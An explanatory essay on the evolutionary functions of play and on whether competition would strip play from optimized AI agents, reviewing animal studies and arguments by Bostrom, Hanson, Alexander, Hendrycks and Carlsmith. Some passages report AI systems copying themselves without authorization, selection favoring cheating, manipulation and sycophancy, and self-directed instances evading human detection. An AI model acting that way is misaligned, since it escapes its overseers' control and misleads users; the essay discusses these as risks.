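# Why Play, Art, Humor and Curiosity Evolved, and Whether Optimized AI Agents Would Keep Them

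## Why some costly behavior looks useless

Animals and people spend time and energy on play, art, humor and curiosity for no obvious return. Young mammals chase and wrestle without settling any dispute. People carve ornaments, trade jokes and look into questions whose answers they will never use. Such behavior puzzles biologists because it uses up resources and carries risks. Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of pigs, list time, resources and exposure to predators among the drawbacks of play, and *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* adds the risk of injury. Yet most vertebrates and some invertebrates play, according to *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans. The animal-behavior researcher Burghardt (2010), in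 *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, notes that humans and other animals often play more frequently than they fight, mate or even eat.

Engineers build AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions, to score well on some measure. That pressure might leave no room for play. Whether agents would still play depends a good deal on what play does for animals.

### Selection and the price of play

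The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out in *The Selfish Machine*. Individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Where all three hold, traits that lead to more descendants become more common. Biologists call success in leaving descendants "fitness".

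Even a small reduction in fitness adds up over generations. Suppose a population begins with equal numbers of players and non-players, and the only effect of play is that players have 5 percent fewer surviving young. The ratio of players to non-players then falls by 5 percent each generation. After 100 generations, there are about six players for every thousand non-players (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006).

The fact that play is widespread and has lasted suggests, but doesn't prove, that it does the player more good than harm. This inference is common, and Weller and colleagues treat it as a basic principle. *The practicality of practice*, which presents a mathematical model of play, describes an earlier simulation by Auerbach and colleagues in which animals could forage or rest, and a mutant type sometimes played instead of resting. Play had no benefit in the simulation, yet a small proportion of the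 population ended up playing, probably because players used up the limited food faster and the non-players suffered for it.

### Hunger, and what hunger is for

An animal eats because it is hungry, not in order to leave descendants. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* recounts the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between a behavior's proximate cause, which is the mechanism that produces it here and now, and its ultimate cause, which is the reason selection favored it. The mechanism of hunger is fairly well understood. Satiety signals rise sharply after a meal and slowly fade until the urge to eat returns. The evolutionary function of the urge, meaning the effect on survival or reproduction for which selection kept it, is to keep the body supplied with energy.

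The motive for a behavior can differ from its evolutionary function. A well-fed house cat still stalks birds, and people with full cupboards still crave sugar. Selection favors behavior for its results over many generations, and it leaves individuals with wants that usually led to those results in the past. "They do it because it's fun" therefore explains the motive for a behavior but not its function.

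The purpose of curiosity is harder to see than that of hunger. Hunger responds to a lack of food, but according to *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots*, no bodily shortage appears to drive curiosity.

Researchers cannot observe a function directly, but they can test what a proposed function implies about the mechanism. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives disgust as an example. If disgust exists to keep people away from germs, then infectious substances should provoke it more strongly than harmless ones, and people should feel less of it when the source is their own child. A theory of play or music also has to make predictions like these to be more than a plausible story.

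### Five kinds of explanation

Researchers have proposed many functions for these traits, and most of the proposals belong to one of five kinds. A single trait may fit several.

Some researchers think the behavior is practice that builds skills or a body the animal will need later. Karl Groos argued in 1898 that young animals play to perfect instincts such as hunting and fighting. Other researchers treat the behavior as a costly signal, a display that reliably shows a hidden quality because individuals without that quality cannot sustain it. The peacock's train is the textbook case, and *The Evolution of Playfulness, Play and Play-Like Phenomena* extends the underlying idea of selection through mate choice to games and the arts.

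The behavior may also create or strengthen a social bond. Cordoni and Norscia (2024) report in *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play* that when a zoo merged two groups of bonobos, the young animals played most with members of the other group, while the adults used sexual contact for the same purpose. Other costly behavior may come from a drive to explore, which makes finding things out rewarding before the information has any use. This drive may help explain why some parrots work for food they could have for free. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* lists information-gathering among several explanations for this habit, none of which seems to explain it fully.

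Finally, the behavior may be a by-product of another trait that selection favored. Burghardt has suggested that the earliest play arose this way, as fragments of feeding or fighting behavior that had not yet fully developed. On his account, some lineages later put these fragments to use, so a by-product can acquire a function.

### What counts as play

People recognize play in a dog because the dog seems to feel as they do when they play. That method fails with turtles and fish. Burghardt therefore drew up five criteria, and a behavior has to meet every one of them, in at least one respect, to count as play:

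1. The behavior is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's present survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or autotelic.
3. It differs in form or timing from the serious version of the same behavior. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, or come too early in life.
4. The animal repeats it during at least part of its development, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form.
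5. The animal begins it when it is healthy, adequately fed and free from serious stress or strong competing urges. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

A Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shows how the criteria work. When she was several years old, she would seize old shoes and small boxes and shake them as a dog shakes a slipper. She also played tug-of-war with a favored keeper and pulled notebooks out of a keeper's pocket. The shaking resembled part of an attack on prey, but she didn't try to eat the objects. She did it repeatedly, without being forced, in a zoo that fed and protected her.

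"Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal" and means done for its own sake. The word describes a motive, so autotelic behavior can still have a function. Eating for pleasure still feeds the body, and play for its own sake may still train a hunter. Laboratory experiments, mostly with rats, have shown that social play is rewarding in itself. Cordoni and Norscia caution that the evidence for wild animals is indirect. Observers infer the reward from seeing the same pairs meet repeatedly to play, or one animal invite another.

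None of Burghardt's five criteria mentions a benefit. Robert Fagen, whose 1981 book did much to establish the field, had defined play partly by its role in developing or maintaining abilities and relationships. *Playing it cool*, a study of Tibetan macaques, contrasts the two definitions and notes that researchers still dispute the ultimate benefits of play. If play is by definition whatever develops an animal's abilities, researchers can't test whether play develops abilities, and a game that taught the animal nothing would not count as play. Burghardt instead defines play by how the animal behaves. Animals often use the same actions in a play fight as in a real one but perform them differently.

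Some evidence conflicts with his fifth criterion. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas play more in the tense period just before feeding, and more playful adult horses showed more chronic stress. Cordoni and Norscia conclude that social play does not always begin in a relaxed or happy state. Animals may sometimes use it to calm a situation.

### How an AI agent learns

Many AI agents learn by trial and feedback, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that its actions bring more reward over time. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called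 parameters.

The reward is a proxy for the designer's purpose, much as hunger is a proxy for the need for energy, and either proxy can diverge from what it represents. The reward shapes an agent's policy during training, but it does not follow that the trained agent wants reward in any sense. What the trained agent pursues is a separate question.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual stages of training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In pretraining, the model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training raises the total log probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an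 early system trained this way, needed about 13,000 examples, while *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that modern systems often use millions.

Reinforcement learning comes after that. People compare pairs or lists of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The earlier stages give the model text to imitate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning instead gives it feedback on how good its own answer was. Reinforcement learning is also the basis of models that reason through a problem in many steps, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

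To turn a language model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The cycle repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

### Three ways of selecting an AI agent

Selection can act on AI agents in three ways, which favor different traits. The first is training, which selects among behaviors inside a single system by making rewarded responses more likely and others less likely. A habit that doesn't raise the reward may persist if it doesn't lower it either, but it will tend to disappear if the reward favors speed or brevity.

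Customers and developers select among whole AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and notes that people will adopt and copy products that are useful or only appear useful. Boudry and Friederich compare the process to the domestication of animals, in which humans control reproduction. Breeders have produced both meek and vicious dogs to suit their purposes, as well as cocker spaniels with floppy ears, which people find cute. A chatbot's joking manner could likewise last because people like it, even if it did nothing else for the system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for pleasing users also favors sycophancy, and that a flattering chatbot can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

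Human selectors can also keep a costly trait alive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains a simple model in which serving humans reduces the number of copies an AI instance leaves from *m* to *m*(1 − *c*). Self-directed instances avoid this reduction, but those that humans detect incur a penalty *π* and leave *m*(1 − *π*) copies. If detection is perfect, the helpful type leaves more copies whenever *π* is greater than *c*. Detection errors raise the penalty humans need to impose. The same arithmetic applies to other traits, so humans who valued playfulness in AI systems could protect it in the same way, provided they could tell it from an imitation.

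In the third case, agents copy themselves and compete in the open, with no breeder in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this the "ecosystem" scenario and expect it to favor cheating and manipulation. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts the danger but thinks the three researchers overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that current AI systems have already copied themselves, without authorization or explicit prompting, by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that this is not yet a result of evolution.

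*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, controlled version of such competition, in which the experimenters' software did the copying. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors.

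In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the starting average, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens a round, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent.

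Accuracy collapsed in the second market, though nothing there penalized it, because working through a long multiplication takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The agents did not know the payment rule and had no memory or feedback, so they can't have decided to save tokens. In a third condition, where the software removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up if anything, so the rewording of the prompts probably didn't cause the collapse. This is only one model on one narrow task, but it shows that competition can remove a habit that used many tokens even when nobody set out to remove it. A habit that looks useless could survive in the same way if it happened to accompany something the market pays for.

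### The question for each case

A warehouse robot needs energy, as an animal does, but it does not need hunger, because a battery gauge and a simple rule can send it to its charger. A language model in a data center does not have to find energy at all, because the company that runs it supplies the power. The same two questions apply to play, art, humor and curiosity. Does the need that the trait met in animals still exist for an AI agent? If it does, is the animal's way of meeting it the most efficient?

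## Bostrom's scenario of a future without fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how the answer to both questions could be no. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing things people value because it has so far produced minds, language and rising wealth. He replies that past progress may owe a lot to luck, and that even a reliable trend can end. He does not predict the bad outcome, but claims that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out.

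Bostrom's two scenarios mainly concern "uploads", digital minds that engineers would make by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules until, perhaps, no conscious being remains. In the other, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but give up most of what makes life enjoyable. Humor, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, scientific discovery and sport could all disappear. People enjoy these for their own sake, and the taste for them helped their ancestors leave descendants. In the future, reproductive success might instead depend on "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

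### Old tastes and fast copying

Bostrom argues that this hasn't happened already partly because people don't try to maximize their descendants. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Contraception and wealth changed living conditions faster than selection could change human tastes. Bostrom thinks selection would catch up if technology stood still. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, or cultures that favor large families might spread. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman.

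The other part of his answer is that humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years to mature, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations and average incomes have risen. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days, which is faster than any economy grows. Even a civilization that spread in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than unlimited copying would use them up, and average income would fall toward the bare cost of running a mind.

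At that point leisure becomes dangerous. If a mind that earns just enough to pay for its computing takes an afternoon off, a rival that keeps working can use the extra income to make another copy of itself. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are software from the start and need no brain scan. Bostrom considers whether art and jokes might survive as signals of quality, but he suspects that audits could demonstrate quality more cheaply.

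In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the website Qualia Computing republished as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom asks whether a constantly working emulation would suffer or enjoy its work. He warns readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel in its place. This question is separate from whether the emulation would keep its humor, since a mind could enjoy endless work and still have no use for jokes.

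### How a small cost compounds

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing. He distinguishes two ways they could lose to harder-working rivals. They could run out of resources and go extinct, or they could survive, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

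A simple example shows how the two are related. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth, and each could increase it by 5 percent a year. The workers reinvest everything. The players spend one percentage point of that growth on art and games, so their wealth grows by 4 percent. After *t* years, the players' share of the total is:

1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)^*t*)

The players hold 28 percent of the total after 100 years, 13 percent after 200 and less than 1 percent after 500. Their own wealth still grows about fiftyfold in the first century alone. Only their share shrinks, and they might not mind that.

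If total wealth can't keep growing, the same decline in share leaves the players owning less and less, and they head toward extinction. The speed of the decline also depends on how long each round of growth takes. If digital minds completed a round in a day instead of a year, 500 rounds would take about sixteen months.

Bostrom doubts that a small group of eudaemonic agents could keep its property forever alongside much richer rivals. Even if it could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the rivals would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something more worthwhile.

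### Two remedies and a single authority

One remedy is to prevent the hard-working rivals from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original before running it, and error-correcting codes could make random mutations extremely rare. But an agent can also change by learning, growing up, adding new abilities or combining its parts with those of others. To stop these changes, a society might have to ban experiments and stay the same forever. Even without such changes, some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, and their copies would come to dominate. Bostrom therefore calls prevention a non-starter, useful at most as a supplement.

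His other remedy is to tax efficient but joyless ways of living and subsidize eudaemonic ones, since laws and institutions already help determine which traits succeed. Bostrom prefers taxes to a ban because agents without hobbies can be useful. Robots that feel nothing, for example, could make the world so much richer that eudaemonic agents would own more than before, even if their share of the total shrank. In the example above, when the two groups are equally rich, transferring half a percent of the workers' wealth to the players each year would let both groups' wealth grow by about 4.5 percent a year and keep the players' share steady.

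People who value play could pay for it themselves, without any tax, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. First, the workers might become powerful enough to take the players' property, by force or by influencing governments. Second, the players' descendants might lose the taste for play, and the number of playful beings would shrink unless as many workers acquired it. Third, the survival of playful beings in the distant future is a public good, so many people may want it but each can leave others to pay for it.

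The tax creates a new problem, because a country that imposes it grows more slowly than one that doesn't. If a taxed country grows at 4.5 percent a year and an equally rich country of workers grows at 5 percent, the taxed country will have about 8 percent of their combined wealth after 500 years. The competition between players and workers that the tax ended within the country has returned between countries. Bostrom adds that governments that foresaw this might cut their support for play long before they fell behind.

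For this reason he thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could steer evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could survive without being as productive as possible.

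Bostrom also considers another route, a general war over resources in which players and workers wouldn't necessarily be on opposite sides. Some players could join the winning coalition, and if advanced minds could make permanent, verifiable commitments, the winners would have to honor the deal. But a permanent winning coalition would itself be a singleton, and war would be a wasteful and risky way to create one. He also admits that a singleton could turn into lasting oppression, and he leaves open whether anyone should work toward one now.

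### What has to be true

The arithmetic is sound, but whether it describes a real future depends on facts. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of selection that isn't tied to biology, shows which facts matter. If each copy plays exactly as much as its original, the equation takes a simple form:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is the share of its resources that an agent spends on play, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is negative if agents that play more tend to leave fewer copies, and positive if they tend to leave more. Selection reduces play only when it is negative.

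Bostrom's scenario therefore rests on four empirical premises. Play must, on balance, reduce how many times an agent is copied. Agents must differ in how much they play, because if they all play equally, the covariance between play and copying is zero. Selection must be strong and sustained enough for a small disadvantage to outweigh chance. Finally, whoever controls the copying must not favor playful agents enough to cancel their disadvantage. Bostrom treats these conditions as possible rather than established, and most of his critics and successors have concentrated on one or another of them.

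### Play among the poor

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise that play is a net disadvantage. *The Age of Em* describes his vision of a future economy of emulated minds, or "ems", who would reject many of the values that people now hold dear, but he doesn't expect them to reject play. In *Play Will Persist*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that competition would push em wages down to near subsistence. But he points out that foragers and farmers also lived near subsistence and played a great deal. Many animals do too, even though almost all of them have lived close to the limit of what their environment could support.

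Hanson also relies on the common inference that a habit so widespread, which uses so much energy and exposes animals to such danger, must bring some benefit. He quotes an estimate that young animals use 2 to 15 percent of their daily calories on play. He also cites a researcher named Harcourt, who saw southern sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing in shallow pools just before the attack. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their time in the pools the pups spent playing. Hanson suggests that play lets players explore new possibilities, practice, show loyalty, build trust, settle their status and hint at things they would rather not say openly. Ems would still need to do all of this.

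Hanson's history is good evidence that poverty alone doesn't eliminate play, though Bostrom's scenario can make the loss of play under poverty seem almost automatic. It is weaker evidence about minds that engineers can redesign. An em begins as a copy of a human brain and inherits the human ways of practicing and making friends. An AI agent might practice or earn trust in other ways, and if those took fewer resources, play could disappear even though the agent still needed practice and trust. Hanson makes his prediction mainly for the early em era and doesn't claim that it will hold indefinitely.

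### Competition that nobody wants

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) extends the worry from digital minds to competition in general. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One group gives up art to spend more time searching for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After some generations, no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out.

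Alexander calls this kind of trap Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice. Some competitors gain an advantage by giving up something they value, and the others have to follow. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone. He names four restraints that have so far kept competition from eliminating everything people value. There are often spare resources. Bodies have limits, so even a cruel employer gets more work out of people who have slept. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can also coordinate through law or custom.

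Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints. An employer has no reason to give time off to a worker that never tires, and customers lose their influence when they no longer have money to spend. He proposes a single power that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress its competitors, which is close to Bostrom's singleton.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, argues that this is too pessimistic. The rats could agree to limit their consumption and punish those who broke the agreement. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly often learn to cooperate, and people in a market can anticipate problems, which evolution can't. The reply recounts the rivalry between PayPal and X.com, two internet payment companies. Many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks to defeat X.com, which the insider telling the story considers counterproductive. The two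 companies ended their rivalry by merging in 2000.

In this example, rivalry caused the long hours, which probably didn't even raise output. Competition can therefore drive out leisure that was worth keeping on purely economic grounds, and people who notice this can sometimes stop. Nintil also points out that a company that demands extremely hard work will eventually run out of people who want to work there. That protects human leisure, but it would do little for AI agents, since a company could copy its most tireless agent as often as it liked. Nintil concedes that the rats' agreement lasts only as long as they respect one another's rights. This dependence is also Bostrom's first reason for doubting that players could pay their own way.

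### Breeders and customers

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI. He writes about selfishness rather than play, but he argues for two of the premises that Bostrom needs. He expects AI agents to vary because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. He also expects selection to work fast, since many generations of AI could pass in minutes. Selection doesn't require exact copying, because even a system trained from scratch resembles earlier ones if its developers reuse a successful design, the same data or the same training environment. Hendrycks agrees with Bostrom that unprecedented worldwide coordination could stop the process.

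None of this shows that play would disappear. Careful working disappeared from the simulated market of arithmetic agents because the market charged for each token and did not reward accuracy. A market with different prices would have eliminated other habits.

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks focuses on who decides which traits selection favors. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they think Hendrycks shifts from this broad sense of the term to a narrower one, in which selection is blind. They consider current AI systems still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

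Competition continues under domestication, but different traits win. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer over the decades because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. An equally strong preference for playful agents would make the covariance between play and copying positive in the Price equation. A company that buys an agent to process invoices has no such preference. Boudry and Friederich don't discuss play, but their argument implies that it could thrive in one part of the market and vanish from another.

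Boudry and Friederich's reply has limits, some of which they acknowledge. "Domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems for their skill at killing. AI systems could also "go feral" and copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich suspect that even then, very intelligent systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such systems could choose to keep or drop play, depending on what they valued.

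Bostrom's point about countries also applies to the domestication analogy. A company that keeps a charming but slow agent takes on an extra expense, and it may have to drop the agent if its competitors avoid that expense. Domestication works like Bostrom's tax and subsidy without a world authority, so it protects play only while competition leaves the companies doing the breeding with money to spare.

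### Working now and playing later

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes leisure and beauty among the goods that intense competition might erode. He separates three things that usually go together in human life, which are the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Tireless AI workers could likewise earn resources that someone else spends on games and music, so play would still exist even if the workers themselves never played.

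Carlsmith also examines the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can do whatever their most ruthless rivals do and differ only in how they use the winnings. In the earlier example, the players could keep their half share by reinvesting the full 5 percent for 500 years, then start playing. But the competition may never end, in which case they would have to put off play forever. Bostrom mentions eudaemonic agents who survive only by perpetually suppressing their inclinations.

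Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases because everyone involved has a reason to agree to stop. He thinks Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish them well enough from a harder problem, in which one side doesn't want to stop. His example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Competitors who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't match that speed without burning it up too, and they would have nothing to offer the locust in exchange for slowing down.

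How much the players would lose depends partly on military facts that nobody knows yet. One commenter on the talk estimates a chance of about 80 percent that whoever reaches resources first could defend them with little effort. In that case, players could keep what they held and would lose only what the locusts reached first, so their share would shrink but they would not go extinct. Other commenters asked for the reasoning behind the estimate and got only a short sketch.

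Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least where locust-like agents are involved. He also finds these limits frightening, because an authority strong enough to impose them could bring tyranny or stagnation. He is unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and their strategies might keep changing, as species do in an ecosystem. He says that how much joy, beauty or creativity would remain depends on how closely these are tied to growth and power, and on whether extreme competition would separate them.

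## Meerkats and the purpose of play

Hanson expects emulated minds to keep playing because they would still need practice, trust and a settled place in the group. His argument assumes that play provides these things. The biologist Lynda Sharpe spent five years testing whether it does this for wild meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups of up to fifty in southern Africa. Young meerkats rear up on their hind legs, clasp each other around the shoulders and push until one falls over and the other pins it down. In Scientific American's *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, Sharpe writes that they spend about 6 percent of their waking day playing.

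Meerkats have a lot to gain from fighting well and from getting along. One dominant pair produces about 80 percent of a group's pups, so a meerkat of either sex usually has to win dominance to breed. The other members feed the pups and watch for predators, and meerkats in larger groups grow, survive and breed better.

Sharpe couldn't stop wild meerkats from playing, so she relied on natural differences in how much they played. She followed 45 pups from eight litters, each litter in a different group. When meerkats wrestle, they form a ball of fur with only their tails sticking out. Sharpe's *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) describes how she crawled among the animals each morning and drew colored rings on their tails. The differences were large. In one litter of nine, Mimi played twice as often as her littermates Bandit and Elf.

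### Four benefits that did not appear

Meerkat pups that play-wrestled a lot did not improve more or later win more of the serious fights over who breeds, which counts against the idea that play-wrestling is practice for fighting. In her doctoral thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) found that the animals that won dominance had played no more often, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Duncan (2018) later found that weight has the greatest influence on which meerkats become dominant, so a pup might do better to spend its spare energy on growing.

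Sharpe tested whether play reduces aggression by watching pups four to ten weeks old compete for food. Adults tend to feed whichever pup is closest, and pups fight fiercely for the place beside a generous adult. Sharpe followed one pup at a time and recorded what happened whenever another came within a meter. Playful pups attacked as often as the others did, and favorite playmates fought each other as much as pairs that rarely played. Two pups were no less likely to fight in the ten minutes after they had played together. Females that often played with the group's dominant female got no better treatment from her when she turned aggressive late in pregnancy.

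If play strengthens an animal's bond with its group, frequent players should help more and stay longer. Sharpe counted how often each meerkat gave food to younger pups, stood guard and cleared debris from the burrows. She also counted the days it spent babysitting, which means going without food to stay with the newborns. Animals that played more did not do more of any of these things, and they did not leave home later. Bandit played little but became his group's most dedicated babysitter and stayed until he was three, while a very playful pup named Goblin left at eleven months.

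The last test concerned alliances. Meerkats usually leave home with companions of their own sex, and larger parties are better fed and more likely to drive out competitors. For each animal that left, Sharpe compared its companions with similar animals it could have left with but didn't. The young meerkats had played equally often with both. Males were also no more likely to take their favorite playmates along on short visits to neighboring groups.

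Sharpe concluded that play probably cannot provide these benefits, and that other mammals are unlikely to use it for them either. Her results don't support so broad a claim. With 45 independent animals, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a simple correlation between play and a later outcome only if the correlation is at least about 0.4, so she could have missed a modest benefit. All her pups also played to some extent. If an animal needs a certain minimum of play and gains nothing from more, comparing frequent players with infrequent ones would show no effect, even though a pup that never played might suffer badly.

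### Better results in other species

Findings on yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels of the American West, seem to contradict those on meerkats. According to The Scientist's *Behavior Brief*, researchers in Colorado recorded more than 27,000 social interactions and found that a marmot's rank in play correlated with its dominance later in life. They suggested that play helps marmots establish their hierarchy. But large, strong marmots may win both at play when young and in real fights when older, in which case early play would predict later rank without affecting it.

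The same doubt applies to friendship in wolves. *In wolves, play behaviour reflects the partners' affiliative and dominance relationship* (Cafazzo, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2018) separated relaxed play from competitive play. Pairs that spent more time in relaxed play also had more friendly contact outside play. In packs of mixed ages, pairs that did more of both kinds exchanged less aggression. Play may have made these wolves friendlier, or wolves that were already friendly may have chosen to play together.

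What play does may also depend on the type of society. *Adult play and the evolution of tolerant and cooperative societies* (Palagi, 2023) proposes that natural selection favors social play among adults in some species with complex social lives. Meerkats cooperate closely, but dominant females bully their own daughters, so the species may be a poor guide to what play does in more tolerant groups.

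Pigs should be ideal for testing the practice theory because their play fights closely resemble real ones, apart from the lack of injuries. In many species, a stronger animal holds back during play or lets its partner sometimes win, but pigs don't seem to do this. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020) recorded the play fights of 263 piglets for 90 minutes a day on six days, then worked out each piglet's position in its group's network of playmates. When the pigs were eight weeks old, the researchers staged a fight between each one and a stranger, and three days later they mixed the pigs into new groups. They counted scratches after the staged fight, a day after mixing and three weeks after mixing.

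Pigs that had received play invitations from many partners had fewer scratches after the staged fight (*p* = 0.01). No other measure of network position clearly predicted injuries at any point. With four kinds of network measure and three counts of scratches, there were at least twelve comparisons. If play had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about an 11 percent chance of at least one result this strong.

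Weller and colleagues used pigs from the same research farm, probably including many of the same animals, to test whether play teaches a pig to judge its chances in a fight. They staged fights between 19 pairs of frequent players, which had averaged about 41 recorded play fights, and 19 pairs of infrequent players, which had averaged about 13. A pig that compares itself with its opponent should give up early against a much heavier one, while a pig that judges only its own strength should fight to its own limit whoever the opponent is. The researchers expected frequent players to compare themselves with their opponents, but the frequent players' fights matched the simpler strategy of judging only their own strength. The infrequent players' fights matched neither strategy. Play may therefore teach pigs how strong they are.

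The effects of play fighting may also differ between males and females. An earlier pig study that Weller and colleagues cite linked frequent play fighting to more wins in females and fewer in males. *Socialisation and its effect on play behaviour and aggression* found a correlation between early play fighting and later aggression in females, although males play fought more.

Studies of hamsters have added to the disagreement over whether play fighting affects later contests. Part of the benefit may be faster recovery from defeat, which a count of wins would not measure. Burleson, Cooper and colleagues reported in 2016 that hamsters allowed to play as juveniles were less affected by social stress as adults. Hamsters that have lost badly tend to behave submissively afterward, even toward a harmless stranger, and those deprived of play did so more.

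The studies most relevant to evolution measure survival and breeding directly. The National Institute for Play describes Robert Fagen's ten-year field study of brown bears on Admiralty Island, Alaska. Cubs that played more were more likely to survive to independence, even after Fagen and his co-author accounted for food supply and the condition of the cubs and their mothers. Among wild horses, foals that played more were more likely to reach their first birthday. Young Belding's ground squirrels that played more were better at balancing on a horizontal stick, and the females among them raised more young in their first breeding season.

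### Healthy players and lonely rats

Well-fed animals play more and also survive better, so food alone could make play look useful. *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, 2002) reports that wild meerkats given extra food for four to eight weeks played more than twice as much as those given none. The horse study is open to the same objection, because playful foals also took more resources from their mothers, who lost more body condition. The bear study is stronger because it accounted for food and body condition, though no one can measure every difference between thriving and struggling cubs.

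In the comments on her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), Sharpe argues that her negative results are in a way more useful than positive ones. She reasons that a link between play and fighting success would have shown only that meerkats may learn to fight by playing, while the lack of a link shows that they don't. But an unmeasured difference between pups can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one. If weaker pups played more, play could help them catch up, and the data would show no correlation between play and fighting success.

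Researchers can avoid this problem by preventing play, usually by raising a young rat alone. As adults, these rats handle tense social encounters badly and tend either to attack or to flee. But the lack of play may not be the cause, because the rats also grew up without touch, company and everything else young rats do together, and isolation is itself stressful. Sharpe cites studies in which an hour of play a day was enough to make isolated rats normal. This suggests that play was what they lacked, although the hour also gave them company.

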